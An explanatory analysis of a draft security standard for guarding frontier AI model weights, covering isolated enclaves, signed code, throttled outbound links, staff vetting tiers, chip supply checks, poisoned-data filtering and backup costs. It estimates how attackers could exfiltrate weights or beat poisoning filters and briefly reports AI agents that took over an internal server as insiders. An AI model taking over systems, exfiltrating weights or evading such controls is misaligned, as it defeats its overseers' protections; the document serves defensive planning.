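Her computer is on a network with no connection to the internet. Links to the company's other Red Zones pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

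She can write and try out code on this network, but the weights are in a weight enclave, a more restricted network that runs only approved programs. She cannot log in there and type commands. Her code must pass tests and receive a digital signature, without which the accelerators will not run it. The server that houses each accelerator cannot access the accelerator's memory, so an intruder who controls the server still cannot read the weights. Any operation on the weights themselves needs approval from two people, one of whom must be in the highest staff tier.

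Her results leave the enclave over a link whose hardware limits its speed. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the exact limit. At one megabit per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days. The link could still carry around 20,000 words a second, which is plenty for reading results. But the assumed attacker can work for years, so a cautious company might limit the link to a tenth of that speed, making the theft take about five years.

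### Who may enter

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights.

| Tier | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel; accept dual authorisation |
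| 5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. The dispute at ByteDance could have begun and ended between two checks, so monitoring and access limits would matter more than screening against someone with a new grievance.

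A private employer cannot search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for Level 5. The SL5 Task Force's June text, *Personnel Screening*, offers two options. A company could enter a formal partnership with the government, which would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. Otherwise it could run the five screening tiers itself, preferably with information from the government. Nevo points out that American nuclear regulation is a precedent for special screening rules.

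Foreign staff complicate both routes. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) said that AI companies depend on many technical staff who are not US citizens and that government clearance takes too long for the industry. The draft leaves open how to screen these staff and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring.

The rules also seem to conflict with the tiers. Every computer on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, and only tier 5 staff may be there without an escort, so an ordinary researcher would need a tier 5 escort all day. If one escort could watch five people, an office of 200 researchers would need 40 escorts. A company would be tempted to put nearly everyone in tier 5, which would defeat the purpose of the tiers. The June text on vetting applies the tier 5 rule to unescorted access to enclaves, which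 would be more practical, but the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* from the same edition keeps the rule for Red Zones.

### Chips and data from outside

Current accelerators do not fully meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory. Manufacturers have to design the required features into the chip, so AI companies need to ask for them years ahead.

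The company must also keep a list of its suppliers, extend its security terms to their subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It tests a sample of accelerators to confirm, for instance, that they reject unsigned code. Sampling is much more likely to detect widespread faults than to detect a few altered chips. If 100 of 10,000 accelerators are faulty, a random sample of 100 has nearly a two in three chance of including at least one. If only ten are faulty, the chance falls to about one in ten.

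Outside data goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic filters look for poisoned examples and hostile instructions, and people review what the filters flag. The company keeps samples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the filter checked each file, so that it can recheck old data with a better filter.

The draft's summary says that data stays in staging until it has passed both automatic and human checks, but the detailed rule requires human review only of data that the filters have set aside. Nobody would then look at a poisoned file that the filters missed. But reviewing everything is unrealistic. If filters set aside 1 per cent of a billion documents, reading just those at one minute each would take one person about 95 years of full-time work. The draft therefore lets companies review a sample.

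Thiergart and colleagues say that today's filters cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. An attacker can also submit extra documents to make up for those the filter catches. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as in Anthropic's experiment, and the filter catches 90 per cent, the attacker can submit 2,500. The filter would catch about 2,250 of them, and the company would then know to search for the rest, but only if somebody recognised that the caught documents belonged together.

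### How the draft fares against sabotage

Several of these controls would hinder saboteurs as well as thieves. An attacker could not use a stolen account like the one at Stryker from the internet, and signed code would prevent an intern from quietly altering the training software. Dual authorisation could stop a mass deletion if the company put deletions on its list of dangerous commands.

The draft lists availability as an aim alongside confidentiality and integrity, but it includes little to keep a damaged system running. One exception is its advice to have more than one supplier for critical parts. Its three physical protection controls cover unescorted access, entry vestibules and stray radio signals. It includes none of NIST's contingency-planning controls, which cover backups and alternative sites.

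A second secure building takes as long to build as the first. By Thiergart and colleagues' own criterion, it therefore belongs in a draft about measures with long lead times, even if later versions will build on government standards that already include contingency planning.

The draft's building rules come from ICD 705, the US government's directive on rooms for handling intelligence secrets. The rules that apply depend on whether a company mainly fears theft of weights and keys or also fears sabotage, but the draft does not list them for each case. Even applying all of them would leave gaps, such as fire and loss of cooling, because they mainly concern eavesdropping and secret entry.

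Responders must arrive within five minutes of an alarm if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. At the ambulance operator's East site, an intruder who has forced the outer door needs seven more minutes to reach the accelerators. Responders who arrive after 15 minutes might still catch a thief on his way out, but they would be eight minutes too late to stop a saboteur from reaching them. Accelerators cannot run inside a locked container, so a server hall should use the five-minute limit.

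Some protections against theft make an outage more likely. If a link needs two encryption devices and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the link will be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours if it needed only one. Two such links side by side, failing independently, would both be down at once for about two minutes a year, but they need four devices. The draft lists this kind of redundancy as an open question.

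The draft standard also suggests that chips might erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. An intruder could then interrupt a training run by setting off the sensors, without learning anything. The ban on typing commands in the enclave could also slow recovery, because engineers would have to test and sign each repair program before running it. A company could reduce this delay by preparing and signing its recovery tools in advance.

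### Does one enclave put everything in one building?

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to spread one training run across several sites. They speculate that couriers could instead carry updates between sites once a day. They do not discuss what the rule means for physical loss, so the estimates here come from an analysis of the draft and are not the Task Force's findings.

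The rule puts each training run in one building, but a company may have several enclaves and so can keep copies of a model in different buildings. The rule also makes copying checkpoints elsewhere slower, because a copy of the weights is too large for the restricted outbound link and has to travel on encrypted drives.

Suppose it takes six hours to prepare a drive, deliver it and check the copy. With a checkpoint every six hours, the newest off-site copy could be 12 hours old when the main building is destroyed. To lose no more than eight hours of training, the limit the ambulance operator set, the company would have to save a checkpoint and send a courier every two hours. A courier can also lose a drive or be robbed, so the keys should travel separately.

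The company has four main choices.

| Arrangement | If the main building is lost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave, no copy elsewhere | Training starts again from the beginning | None |
| One enclave and a distant vault | Training resumes when new hardware is ready | A secure room, couriers and guards |
| Two enclaves that split the same number of accelerators | Half the computing survives | A second special building; smaller training runs |
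| Two full-sized enclaves | Training resumes from the last copy | Nearly twice the hardware |

Nevo expects full-scale Level 5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars but does not estimate the cost of a single enclave. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a second 100-megawatt enclave would cost $5 billion before any special construction. A vault needs no accelerators, but keeping two people on duty around the clock would require at least nine vetted staff working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays.

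If the second enclave lasts five years, it costs about $1 billion a year. Assuming a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing the main building, the second enclave is worth its price as insurance alone only if it would prevent at least $200 billion of harm if the building were lost. A vault that costs $5 million a year would have to prevent only $1 billion. For a leading model, retraining and several months of lost research could plausibly cost that much.

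The vault is therefore clearly the first thing to buy. A second enclave is easier to justify if it does useful work in normal times or if the danger grows. If the annual chance of losing the main building were 10 per cent, which might be realistic near a war, the second enclave would have to prevent only $10 billion of harm to be justified. It also needs its own power and cooling, and the draft does not specify how far Red Zones should separate such systems.

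### Do markets already protect availability?

Banerjee and Aarne describe availability as "well-addressed by market incentives", because companies lose revenue and customers when they have outages. Their example of an attack on availability is denial of service. If they are right, a security standard can reasonably concentrate on theft and tampering.

The drone strikes of 2026 provide some support for this view. Amazon customers who used several zones withstood the loss of one site, and VK says it did too. Commercial incentives had therefore produced good protection against the loss of a single building.

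They had not produced enough protection against the loss of several, as the permanent data losses at Amazon and Yandex showed. Yandex responded partly by excluding liability for drone attacks, which left more of the risk with its customers. The Russian government ordered operators to reserve spare capacity instead of relying on the market to provide it.

Customers see prices every month and remember ordinary outages, but they have little way of comparing how providers would cope with a war. Companies also bear only part of the harm from an attack, as in the ambulance example. Nevo adds that a company that spends more on security than its competitors may fall behind them.

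Distant backups were on sale before the strikes, and many customers chose not to buy them. A defender of markets could point to this, and the choice may have been sensible for a shop. But a hospital's patients had no say in the decision, and some customers could not legally store their data abroad.

The argument is weaker still for the companies that need Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to create more value through a company's internal research than through sales to customers. No customer would then complain if a training run stopped. The company would want to protect the run, but might prefer to spend the money on a larger run. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that a company sabotaged just as AI began to speed up research might never catch up. A government that feared this outcome would have reason to pay for more protection than the company would buy.

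### What AI companies have reached

Thiergart said in May 2025 that companies did not publicly state their Security Levels. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3, and that a few might be starting on parts of Level 4. Others seemed to be much further behind. This was one specialist's informal judgement, and it is now well over a year old.

Published plans were not much more ambitious when Nevo reviewed them. Google DeepMind planned to use Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These plans covered future models, so they do not show how well either company protected its existing ones.

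OpenAI's 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident provides more direct evidence, although it does not give a Security Level. The agents that took over its internal server were acting as insiders. A Level 3 system should withstand such insiders, so at least part of the research network fell short of that level. The weights may have had stronger protection.

Nevo says no existing facility can make full use of a leading AI system while defending it against the most capable states. The SL5 team plans to build a prototype with AI companies, test its physical security and measure how much an isolated network slows researchers down, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The team could also use the prototype to time a full recovery from a copy delivered by courier, which would help companies decide where to keep their backups.
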